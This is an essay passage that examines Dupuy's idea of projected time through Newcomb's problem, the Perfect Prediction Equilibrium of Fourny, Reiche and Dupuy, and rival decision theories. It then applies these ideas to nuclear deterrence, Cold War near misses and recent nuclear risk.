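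The American philosopher David Lewis discussed an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for a favour today, Jack would presumably refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for a favour straight after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would say yes. Lewis called revising the past in this way "backtracking". He allowed that it makes sense in special contexts but thought people normally keep the past fixed when they imagine acting differently.

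Dupuy wants people to backtrack whenever others can foresee what they will do. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) gives the example of two entangled photons, whose measurements are correlated although neither causes the other. A more familiar example is a barometer, whose needle falls before a storm but does not cause it. But nobody would try to prevent a storm by holding up the needle, so it takes a further argument to show that people should ever act on such a correlation.

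### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that philosophers use to test such cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before she arrived, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what she would do and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this.

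| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already either put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box or left it empty, and either way the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, and her choice doesn't affect *q*, then taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000*q* on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000.

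The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One box is worth more whenever *p* exceeds 50.05 per cent, so the argument does not require a perfect predictor.

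Philosophers still disagree. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking only one.

Dupuy argued in papers of 1992 and 2000 that both sides reason correctly, but within different conceptions of time. The person who takes both boxes reasons in occurring time, where the past is the same whatever she chooses. The person who takes one box reasons in projected time. She thinks that if she had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the earlier prediction would have been different. On his Stanford University page, Dupuy connects the theory of rational choice with Diodorus's Master Argument. One premise of that argument is that the past is fixed, which the one-boxer's reasoning calls into question.

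This also helps with Shores's question about how, in projected time, the future could depend on present actions causally but not counterfactually. In the version Dupuy worked out with Fourny and Reiche, people who imagine acting differently hold constant the accuracy of the prediction rather than the future itself. Had the player taken both boxes, the future would have been different, and the predictor would have foreseen that future.

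*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) reaches a similar diagnosis through probability theory. It shows that the two recommendations come from two ways of breaking down the joint probability of the choice and the prediction. On this view, the puzzle leaves out a piece of information, and each side makes a different assumption about it.

If that is right, though, the missing information is about the predictor, not time. Suppose the predictor relied on a questionnaire that the player filled in last week. If she changes her mind in front of the boxes, her answers stay the same, and so does the prediction. If the predictor instead built an exact working model of her brain and watched what it chose, it is much more natural to say that a different choice would have gone with a different prediction. Players cannot pick whichever conception of time they like, because the right one seems to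 depend on how the predictor works.

### An outcome that survives being foreseen

Economists and military strategists study games in which the players try to foresee each other's moves. In 2000, Dupuy conjectured that if all the players reasoned like one-boxers, they would reach a single, predictable, and efficient outcome. Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist, worked with Dupuy and Stéphane Reiche to prove this for one class of games. They call the outcome the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

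The class is fairly narrow. It covers games with a finite number of moves in which players take turns and can see every earlier move, which game theorists call perfect information. There are no chance events, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The unusual assumption is that every player believes the others correctly foresee how the game will go, and would have foreseen it just as well if it had gone differently. Everyone knows that everyone reasons this way.

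The simplest example is the assurance game. Peter can either decline to deal with Mary, in which case nothing happens, or trust her, for example by sending her goods before she pays. Mary can then pay or keep the goods without paying.

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter declines | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she cheats | −1 | 2 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she pays | 1 | 1 |

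Game theorists normally solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. If Peter has sent the goods, Mary gets 2 by cheating and only 1 by paying, so she cheats. Peter foresees this and declines to trade, so they both get 0. They would both have preferred to trade, but Mary's promise to pay is not credible, because she will have no reason to keep it once she has the goods.

Fourny and his co-authors start from the beginning of the game and ask of each outcome whether the players could all know in advance that the game would end there. An outcome fails this test if foreseeing it would make an earlier player avoid it. More exactly, they discard an outcome if some player on the way to it has another move that guarantees that player something better, counting only the outcomes not yet discarded. They compare this to the time traveller who kills his own grandfather and so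 is never born to make the journey.

In the assurance game, the players cannot foresee that Mary will cheat. If Peter foresaw it, he would decline and get 0 instead of −1, and Mary would never have the chance to cheat. On this reasoning, cheating is therefore not a possible outcome. Peter can get 0 by declining or 1 by trusting Mary, so he trusts her. Mary pays, and they both get 1.

Mary's reasoning is harder to accept than Peter's, because she already has the goods when her turn comes. A two-boxer would cheat by keeping them, since nothing she does now can undo Peter's decision. A one-boxer reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and sent nothing. Since he did send the goods, she concludes that she cannot consistently cheat.

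The same method changes the outcome of a longer game called Take-or-Leave. A referee puts dollars on a table one at a time. Two players, Peter and Mary, take turns, with Peter going first. On each turn, a player either takes the pile and ends the game or leaves it to grow. By backward induction, each player expects the other to take the pile next turn, so Peter takes the first dollar. Fourny and his colleagues adjust the payoffs slightly so that neither player is indifferent between options. With perfect prediction, Peter cannot foresee Mary taking the pile on her first turn, because he would then have taken it first. Mary therefore leaves it, and the same argument applies at each of her later turns. The pile keeps growing until the last move, and Peter gets a payoff of 5 instead of 1.

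### Why there is always exactly one solution

The three authors prove that every game in their class has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. In the proof, the first player compares the worst remaining outcome under each move. Since the player is never indifferent, one of these is the best of the worst cases, and it rules out any outcome under the other moves that the player likes less. Removing those outcomes may improve the worst case under another move, which rules out more outcomes. This continues until only one move has any outcomes left. Some outcome always remains, because an outcome is removed only when there is a better one left under another move. The next player then repeats the procedure, and since the game is finite, the players eventually reach a single result.

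They also prove that the equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome in the game is better for all the players. Each discarded outcome was eliminated because some player liked it less than every outcome that remained under one of that player's other moves. The equilibrium survived the same comparison, so that player must prefer it to the discarded outcome, which therefore cannot be better for everyone.

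The equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but the authors point out that it is not always better for both players than the result of backward induction. Suppose Mary gets 5 when Peter declines to trade with her, perhaps because she then sells to someone else, and the other figures stay the same. Under backward induction, Peter still declines because he expects her to cheat, and Mary gets 5. With perfect prediction, he trusts her, she pays, and she gets only 1.

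Their method avoids a well-known difficulty with backward induction, because perfect prediction does not require assuming that players would be rational at points they never reach. In Take-or-Leave, a player who uses backward induction asks what rational players would do at the fourth or fifth dollar. But players who are rational in that sense stop at the first dollar, so anyone who reaches the fifth has evidence that someone was not rational. Game theorists have argued for decades about whether the reasoning is still sound. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, Robert Stalnaker denied it, and Joseph Halpern showed that they were interpreting a counterfactual statement differently.

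But it is also awkward, because Peter's option of declining is what rules out cheating, yet in the final solution he cannot decline either. Fourny and colleagues reply that this is how a proof by contradiction works. They assume that Mary cheats, deduce that Peter declines, and conclude that the assumption was false, without asserting that he declines. The logic is sound if the players are transparent to each other in every case, including cases that never arise, but the proof gives little reason to believe that they are.

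### When players choose at the same time

In many dangerous situations, people act without seeing what the others have done. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extended the theory to games in which the players choose simultaneously. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so on the usual theory both defect.

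Fourny solves the game by repeated elimination. A player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so no player would knowingly accept an outcome that gives them 0. This removes the two outcomes in which only one player defects. A player who cooperates is now sure of getting 2, so neither would knowingly accept 1. This removes joint defection and leaves only joint cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in 1983 with a shorter argument. He reasoned that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must make the same choice, so they should make the one that is best for them when both make it. Fourny's method also works for games in which the players are in different positions.

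However, simultaneous games may have no solution of this kind. Fourny tested 12 million games in which each player had three options, and about 9 million had a solution. When a solution exists, it is unique and Pareto optimal. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), he extended the theory to games in which players see some earlier moves but not others, and again proved that each has at most one solution.

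The game of chicken is one of the games in which Fourny's procedure fails, and it bears directly on Dupuy's method. Two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and get 0. Each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so neither would knowingly accept a crash, and the procedure eliminates that outcome. But with the crash eliminated, going straight guarantees 3, so each driver would now reject any outcome that gives them less. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the procedure eliminates every outcome.

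In the game of chicken, the drivers' only reason to swerve is that they might crash, and they lose that reason once they are sure a crash cannot happen. The same difficulty led Dupuy to keep the catastrophe in the future with a small weight, ε, which Fourny's mathematics does not allow.

### Managing the news

Most specialists who take both boxes accept causal decision theory, under which an act is judged by what it is likely to cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out an influential version in 1978. They distinguished the probability that the million *would be* in the box if the player took only that box from the probability that it *is* there given that she takes only that box. If her choice has no effect on the contents, the first probability is the same whether she takes one box or both, but the second can vary greatly with her choice, which is evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

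Lewis (1981) objected that one-boxing is an irrational way of "managing the news", since the player arranges to receive good news about something she cannot change. James Joyce, in a 1999 book on causal decision theory, imagined an exchange between Irene, who took one box and is rich, and Rachel, who took both and is not. Irene asks why Rachel did not take one box too. Rachel answers that she is the kind of person the predictor expects to take both, so there was never $1 million for her to take. She may wish she had been a different kind of person, but leaving the $1,000 behind would not have made her one.

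These philosophers' objection applies to Dupuy, although none of them was answering him. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis wrote more than ten years before his 1992 paper, and Joyce was arguing against a whole school of thought. Dupuy (1994) himself clearly described the reasoning they object to. In *Temps et rationalité*, he examined several habits that economists call irrational, including weakness of will and throwing good money after bad. He found that people with these habits behave as though they had power over the past and watched themselves from outside. He saw the same pattern in one-boxing but still defended it as rational.

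Two of Dupuy's cases illustrate the dispute. In the 1950s, the British statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Fisher was wrong about cancer, but if he had been right, people who gave up smoking would have hidden a symptom of the trait without lowering their risk of cancer. The other case is what Dupuy calls Max Weber's paradox. As the New Statesman (2025) explains, John Calvin taught that God had already decided who would be saved, and that a virtuous life was the best sign of it. Believers could not change the decision, but Weber, a founder of sociology, thought that many of them worked hard and lived strictly to see the sign in themselves.

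Dupuy could reply by pointing to Weber's Calvinists, because he mostly wants to change what people do. If they changed their lives for the sake of a sign, a town might repair its dam for a similar reason, whether or not philosophers accept the reasoning. But this reply defends the method as a useful habit of mind and gives up the claim that it is a second form of rationality. It also makes the method fragile, since a townswoman who reads Lewis may stop using it.

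### What one-boxers can answer

One-boxers answer the charge of irrationality by pointing out that they end up richer. They say it is strange to call a way of reasoning rational if it reliably makes people a thousand times poorer. Lewis replied that the predictor had decided to reward irrational people, and that rational people can't be blamed for the prizes on offer. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* argues that in these problems any decision theory may cause its followers to miss money that others collect. It also criticizes Nikk Effingham and Huw Price, who hold that certain kinds of information about the future make one-boxing rational. Their position is close to what Dupuy needs, because the people in his projected time also believe they know something about a future that already exists.

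Evidential decision theory gives the one-boxer a general rule, which is to choose the act that would be the best news, weighing outcomes by their probability *given* the act. Its defenders can avoid the worst conclusion about smoking. If Fisher's trait worked by making people want to smoke, a person who notices this desire already has the bad news, and she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Critics reply that people do not always know their own desires so well.

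The rule helps Dupuy less than he supposed in 1994. It recommends taking one box when the player cannot see whether the million is there. But in the assurance game, Mary already knows that Peter has sent the goods, so the best news she could receive about her own choice is that she will keep them and get 2. She is like a player who can see the million in its box and is still supposed to leave the other $1,000 behind.

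Fourny insists that his theory is not evidential. Like causal theorists, he asks what would have happened if the player had chosen differently, but he answers that the prediction would have been different too. He suggests that a player might think of it this way because she cannot tell whether she is making the real choice or is part of the predictor's simulation. This describes a third position clearly, but it assumes that the prediction depends on the choice, which two-boxers deny.

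In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered a reason for it, which they called functional decision theory. Under this theory, a player should treat her choice as the answer that her way of reasoning gives to the problem. If the predictor worked through the same reasoning yesterday, it got the same answer, as two calculators both show 12 when someone enters 7 + 5. She should therefore choose the answer that would be best for that reasoning to give, both in her own head and in the predictor's. This means that she should take one box, and that Mary should pay even though she can see the goods. A smoker with Fisher's trait may as well smoke, because a gene does not work through her reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general account of what else would be different if a given piece of reasoning gave a different answer.

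Functional decision theory supports the dependence Dupuy needs only where someone has modelled the reasoning of the people who will act later, as a council might when it asks whether its successors will maintain a dam. The theory does not support such a dependence for the rain or the age of the dam's concrete, because neither depends on anyone's reasoning.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) offer a different defence of one-boxing, arguing that a rational person's intentions must be consistent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which works only if the player follows through after hitting the ball. The argument fits promises well, since Mary may be unable to sincerely intend to pay while planning to reconsider once the goods arrive. It applies less well to a town facing a flood, which has made no promise to anyone.

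A few people have answered Dupuy directly, including Shores on counterfactuals. The economist David Kreps published comments on Dupuy and two other scholars in 2009, according to the references in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017). Fourny and his co-authors quote Kreps in support of their view, because he saw "no reason to privilege one universal model of behavior" by calling it rational. His point supports the claim that people reason in more than one way, but a causal decision theorist can accept that claim and still think some of those people are making a mistake.

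### Who would do the predicting

Even someone who accepts one-boxing needs a reliable predictor to apply it to catastrophe. In Fourny's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has made thousands of predictions, all of them correct. Nobody has such a record for the future of humanity. Dupuy's position is particularly weak here because he attacks the precautionary principle on the ground that people cannot predict complex systems and never will. If he is right, the people in his loop cannot foresee the future well enough for their present behaviour to depend on it. They can only respond to forecasts, which would have been the same if the future had been different in ways the forecasters missed.

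His answer, which Fourny repeats, is that the players only have to believe that they are transparent to each other. If Peter and Mary both believe this, he trusts her, she pays, and they both get 1, even if neither can read the other's mind. Fourny adds that this might describe honest people quite well, since someone who thinks of herself as transparent is less likely to betray others.

But Peter loses 1 if he trusts Mary and she is secretly a two-boxer. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *r* that she will pay. Trusting her is then worth *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, which is more than the 0 he gets by declining only if *r* is above one half. Ordinary decision theory already tells Peter to trust people who seem reliable, so he does not need a new conception of time to do so. He also has a good reason to check whether Mary is reliable before he trusts her.

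### What happens to the catastrophe

A more basic problem for doomsaying is that the equilibrium leaves out the catastrophe. Suppose a town lies below a dam, and a power company controls the water level. The town can reinforce the dam at a cost of 1, but the work will stop the company from making any profit that year. If the town does nothing, the company can keep the water low and earn 1, or overfill the reservoir and earn 2. If it overfills the reservoir, the dam will burst and the town will lose 100, but the company is insured and will keep its 2.

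Under backward induction, the town expects the company to overfill the reservoir, so it reinforces the dam and loses 1. With perfect prediction, the players cannot foresee a flood, because the town would have reinforced the dam to prevent it. The procedure therefore removes the flood from the possible outcomes. The town then does better by leaving the dam alone, and the company keeps the water low. The town loses nothing and the company earns 1, so both do better than under backward induction.

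This is a good result if the company reasons like a one-boxer, but if it does not, the town drowns. The town should leave the dam alone only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of the company, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss equal to the cost of the repairs. Peter, by comparison, needed to be just over 50 per cent sure of Mary. The larger the possible disaster, the more dangerous it is to rely on the other side's transparency, so the theory is riskiest for the catastrophes that Dupuy cares about most.

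The difficulty is more general because a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium is Pareto optimal, so it can never be a catastrophe that everyone likes less than some other possible outcome. If everyone reasoned as Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy describe, and the conditions of their theorem held, people would avoid every such catastrophe without a prophet. Dupuy accepts that the catastrophe cannot be the loop's fixed point, so he adds an accident with the tiny weight ε.

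However, the theorem covers only games without chance events, so it does not apply when an accident is possible. If the engineer thinks that the dam has one chance in a thousand of bursting even at low water, the town faces an average loss of 0.1, which it can weigh against the cost of the repairs in the ordinary way.

The mathematics therefore supports the hopeful use of projected time much better than it supports doomsaying. It describes how people who can foresee each other's choices might settle on a future they want, as Massé's planners tried to do, or keep promises they would break if they reasoned by backward induction.

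## Nuclear deterrence as Dupuy's main example

Dupuy says nuclear war gave him the template for his method. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several have kept weapons ready to fire within minutes. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy considers three explanations and doubts that any of them is enough: states saw that nobody could gain from a nuclear war, they were lucky, or they deterred each other.

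The third explanation usually takes the form of mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that two nuclear powers will keep the peace if each can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Submarines suit this because an enemy cannot easily find and sink them all first. MAD also requires both sides to leave their own people exposed. If one side built enough shelters or missile defences to survive a war, it might be tempted to start one, and its rival might strike first to prevent that. In *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel*, an essay in Church Life Journal, Dupuy recalls that Bill Clinton tried to reassure Vladimir Putin about a planned American missile shield in June 2000 by telling him, in substance, that Russian missiles could still get through it and destroy the United States.

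### A threat with no purpose once it fails

MAD has a credibility problem. A state threatens to retaliate to prevent a first strike, but once the strike has landed, retaliation cannot prevent it and will probably bring further strikes on the survivors. The American writer Jonathan Schell made this objection in 1982, arguing that the second strike's "raison d'être dissolves the moment the first strike arrives".

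A small game with invented payoffs shows the difficulty. One state decides whether to attack. If it does, the other either yields, perhaps by giving up territory, or retaliates.

| What happens | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | 1 | −1 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

Under backward induction, the defender yields, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. The attacker foresees this and attacks.

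The rules that Fourny and colleagues devised for perfect prediction give the same result. The players cannot both foresee retaliation, because an attacker who foresaw it would stay at home and get 0 instead of −100. With retaliation ruled out, the attacker can get 0 by staying at home or 1 by attacking, so it attacks and the defender yields. The same reasoning that protected Peter in the assurance game, by stopping Mary from cheating, here removes the punishment that was supposed to protect the defender. The defender reasons that if it were going to retaliate, the attacker would have known and stayed away. Since the missiles have arrived, it concludes that it cannot consistently fire back.

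The right choice could be different under functional decision theory, which has the defender adopt whichever policy works best when others can foresee it. A defender that always yields loses 1, while one that always retaliates loses nothing if the attacker foresees the retaliation and 100 if the attacker misjudges the policy. Retaliation is therefore the better policy only if it deters more than 99 attacks in 100.

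Strategists have looked for other ways to make the threat believable. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, writes that a state can limit its own freedom of action, change its future payoffs or manipulate risk. A machine that fired automatically after an attack would be an extreme example of the first. Richard Nixon preferred to look unstable, and told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. He called this his "Madman Theory".

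Zagare (2023) describes a theory he built with Marc Kilgour, in which the players stay rational throughout and some wars are unavoidable. In this theory, a threat works only if the state making it would prefer to carry it out. Zagare says that small conflicts and attacks on allies are especially hard to deter. This fits the many wars that nuclear powers have fought without using nuclear weapons, but it does not make a suicidal threat any more believable. Other theorists were more confident in deterrence. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* cites the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as war becomes more destructive. Theorists who share this view see accidental war as the main remaining danger.

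### Deterrence without a threat

Existential deterrence is the view that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist, whatever their owners say or intend. Dupuy takes it from two American philosophers, Gregory Kavka and David Lewis, and from the strategist Bernard Brodie. Kavka held that the ability to retaliate is enough. Lewis wrote that "You don't tangle with tigers". Someone who meets a tiger doesn't need to know what it intends or whether biting would be rational for it. In the same way, an attacker might expect the enemy's president to yield, but could not rule out that a grieving president, a submarine captain out of contact with headquarters or a faulty computer would set off a retaliatory strike.

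In the game above, a very small doubt about whether the defender will yield is enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker thinks the probability of retaliation is *r*, attacking is worth (1 − *r*) − 100*r* on average, or 1 − 101*r*. This is less than the 0 it gets by staying at home whenever *r* is greater than 1/101, or slightly less than 1 per cent. Even if the defender has every reason to yield and intends to, the attacker should still hold back if it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that events will get out of control and lead to retaliation.

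This solves the credibility problem in ordinary branching time. But the attacker's doubt is well founded only if events really can get out of control, and that might happen even when nobody has attacked.

Brodie called it "a curious paradox" that deterrence works well partly because people fear it may fail in a great crisis. Dupuy applies this to nuclear deterrence as a whole, but a little further on Brodie made the narrower claim that if nuclear deterrence were certain to prevent nuclear attack, it would lose most of its power to prevent "non-nuclear wars". Dupuy quoted this claim in his 2005 lecture but left it out of the later essay. Brodie's point was that leaders avoid conventional war with a nuclear power because it might escalate. He did not say in this passage that a perfectly reliable deterrent against nuclear attack would stop working.

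One version of Dupuy's argument, which the editors of Inference translated and adapted from his French, also raises a doubt about the tiger metaphor. Each state has to believe that the other fears the weapons too. If it suspects otherwise, it has to guess at the other's intentions again, which existential deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The tiger as fate

Dupuy reads existential deterrence as an example of projected time. In the Church Life essay, he argues that neither side can credibly deter the other, although both want to be deterred. Together they therefore imagine a third party, a tiger, that threatens them both. The tiger is humanity's own violence, which people picture as an outside force that will destroy them if they come too close. Dupuy calls this force fate and says that nuclear war is written into the future.

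Dupuy adds that fate needs an accident to carry it out, as in the story of Oedipus, and that the accident may not happen. In his view, nuclear war is therefore both necessary and improbable, which he expresses elsewhere with the tiny weight ε. People remain tied to the catastrophe as their fate, but at a distance from it because the accident has not happened.

Dupuy compares this to Girard's account of the sacred, which protected a community if people kept the right distance from it. But in Girard's theory the sacred works only when people misunderstand it, whereas modern people know that they made up the tiger. Dupuy answers that they suspend their disbelief, as an audience does at a play. An audience can do this partly because nothing depends on it, and a general with ten minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine may find the fiction harder to keep up.

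Lewis's remark does not depend on fate either. Hikers avoid tigers because a tiger might bite them, and they would do so even if they were sure that most tigers would not. Dupuy acknowledges that he departs from Lewis's metaphysics. He has to show that leaders who saw nuclear war as their destiny would be more careful than leaders who thought it had a small chance of happening. If anything, the history of pre-emption suggests that seeing war as destiny is dangerous, because a leader who believes that war is bound to come has a reason to strike first. Dupuy himself describes how nuclear planners prepare to "retaliate in advance" by treating an expected attack as though it had already happened.

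Mian and Pelopidas (2022) offer a contrast to Dupuy's reading by taking up the English historian E. P. Thompson's idea of an "exterminist structure", which includes the weapons and the economic, scientific and political system that supports them. Dupuy writes that in a nuclear crisis leaders look like marionettes moved by forces of their own making. On Thompson's account, people can identify some of those forces, such as budgets, laboratories and careers, and change them without first accepting nuclear war as fate.

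### Near misses

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, explained the absence of nuclear war more simply, as luck. When Errol Morris asked him in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) what had protected humanity during the Cold War, he answered, "We lucked out." By Dupuy's account, McNamara counted 25 or 30 occasions on which the world came very close to disaster.

One of them may have been on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Another Soviet submarine commander later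 doubted Orlov's story.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

The third case depended more on one man's judgment. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five missiles were coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

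In his 2020 article, Dupuy says that near misses count both for and against deterrence, and suggests that McNamara was too hasty. He thinks that repeated near misses helped to keep the peace because they stopped people from getting used to the danger and assuming that the worst would never happen. As a personal example, he describes how his daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an Air France plane on the same route disappeared over the Atlantic. He was still shaken years later, but would not have felt the same if she had flown a year earlier.

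But a near miss can frighten only the people who hear about it. The Soviet Union kept the 1983 false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. American officials did not learn what B-59 was carrying until decades later, so these two episodes could not have kept the public or Western leaders vigilant during the Cold War. The missile crisis as a whole supports Dupuy better, because it was widely known at the time. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. But they did this after a frightening event in their recent past, and people can remember such an event without adopting any special view of the future.

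Petrov's decision is also a problem for one of Dupuy's rules. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy says that in the nuclear age it is necessary to treat every alert as though it were true, and he calls this an essential part of his theory of prophecy. If Petrov had followed this rule, he would have reported an American attack to superiors who had only minutes to respond. Dupuy could answer that we should treat nuclear war itself as the certain catastrophe, and that an officer who feared an accidental war would be slow to believe an alert. That answer is reasonable, but it shows that "assume the worst" is not enough to guide an officer on duty, because he should then raise the alarm if the worst is an enemy attack but wait if it is a war that starts by mistake.

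### What survivors can learn from surviving

McNamara and Dupuy disagree about the effect of the near misses, and the historical record is of limited help in deciding between them. Suppose there were 30 near misses. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be about 4 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 74 per cent. Someone who initially thought the 10 per cent and 1 per cent figures equally likely should conclude, after 30 escapes, that the 1 per cent figure is about 95 per cent likely to be right. On this reasoning, most of McNamara's near misses were probably less likely to lead to war than they seemed.

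But if one of them had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find that they survived, whether the danger was large or small. Some philosophers conclude that survivors cannot count their own survival as evidence that they were safe. Others reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had hit him.

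This problem affects only wars that would leave no survivors. A nuclear exchange that destroyed ten cities would have left billions of witnesses, and it has not happened either. The long absence of smaller nuclear wars is therefore evidence that states seldom choose to use these weapons.

The absence of nuclear war is not evidence that deterrence prevented it. Leaders may have held back because they were horrified by Hiroshima, because they had no quarrel worth a war, or because the weapons were of little use on a battlefield. Dupuy acknowledges in his 2021 article that no historical data can settle whether deterrence works, so he turns to abstract reasoning. He also doubts that states have often practised pure deterrence, since armed forces do not like to give up defending their countries.

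Luck and deterrence could both have played a part. In October 1962, fear of nuclear war probably helped push Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev to seek a compromise. During the crisis, a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo because its government was preparing for that war, and deterrence alone did not decide what the captain would do when he thought the war had started. McNamara's verdict that luck prevented nuclear war is most convincing for such accidents, which deterrence does little to prevent and may make more likely.

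### Threatening to kill millions

Deterrence may be morally wrong even if it works. In his 2021 article, Dupuy presents this objection as three claims that cannot all be true, using an American threat to North Korea as his example. First, if the threat is the only way to keep the peace, people who judge acts by their consequences will say that it is right to form the intention to kill a million North Korean civilians. Second, most people think that killing a million civilians is wrong. Third, on a common principle, it is wrong to intend to do anything that it is wrong to do.

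Kavka gave up the third claim for threats of this kind, because forming the intention may be what ensures that nobody has to act on it. Dupuy says the idea of an intention that prevents its own fulfilment is just a name for the puzzle and doesn't solve it.

Existential deterrence seems to avoid the problem because it does not require the intention. But Lewis noted that war plans are part of a country's military capacity even when its leaders do not intend to use them. Plans need people to carry them out, and the weapons would frighten an enemy much less if it knew that every missile crew would refuse to fire. So even if a president does not intend to kill anyone, the crews still train and promise to do it on command.

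Dupuy uses projected time to reach a harsher conclusion, that even possessing nuclear weapons is a moral abomination. He says that the potential and the actual coincide in projected time, so a state with the means to kill a billion people "has already, as it were, killed them". This argument is hard to reconcile with his own rules. If no nuclear war ever takes place, such a war was impossible in projected time, and the state has killed nobody. He could reply that the catastrophe keeps a small weight in the future, but he would then have to explain why a state bears the full guilt for something almost absent.

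A stronger moral objection does not depend on a theory of time. Suppose nuclear arsenals carry a one in a thousand chance each year of a war that kills a billion people. That is an average of a million deaths a year, and most of the people at risk never agreed to the risk. A defender of deterrence could answer that without nuclear weapons the great powers might fight again as they did from 1939 to 1945, when more than 60 million people died. Settling that argument would require comparing the probabilities of the two kinds of war, which Dupuy says people cannot do. It is also odd that the case Dupuy has worked out most fully for his method is a practice he condemns.

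### The danger in 2025 and 2026

Specialists have become more worried since the book appeared. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The same year, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreement, and France announced plans for a larger arsenal. In January 2025, the United States had announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of its missile defences, which is incompatible with pure MAD.

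SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that the nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but they were moving some from storage onto missiles and aircraft (AFP, *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*). SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. AI is a newer source of error. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could speed up a crisis and give leaders more information than they can handle.

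*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) gives estimates of the risk in several crises. Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war over Cuba had been one in three. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian offensive threatened Crimea. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, on a scale that Bunn says was unprecedented between nuclear-armed states. Nobody can check these probabilities, and the condition attached to the Ukraine estimate was never fully met. But officials acted on that estimate by warning Moscow, in public and in private, of severe consequences.

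Bunn treats nuclear war as the end of a path from peace through crisis and conflict, and he looks for ways to stop the escalation at each stage. This is prevention in occurring time. He puts most weight on avoiding crises, which he sees mainly as a task for foreign policy.

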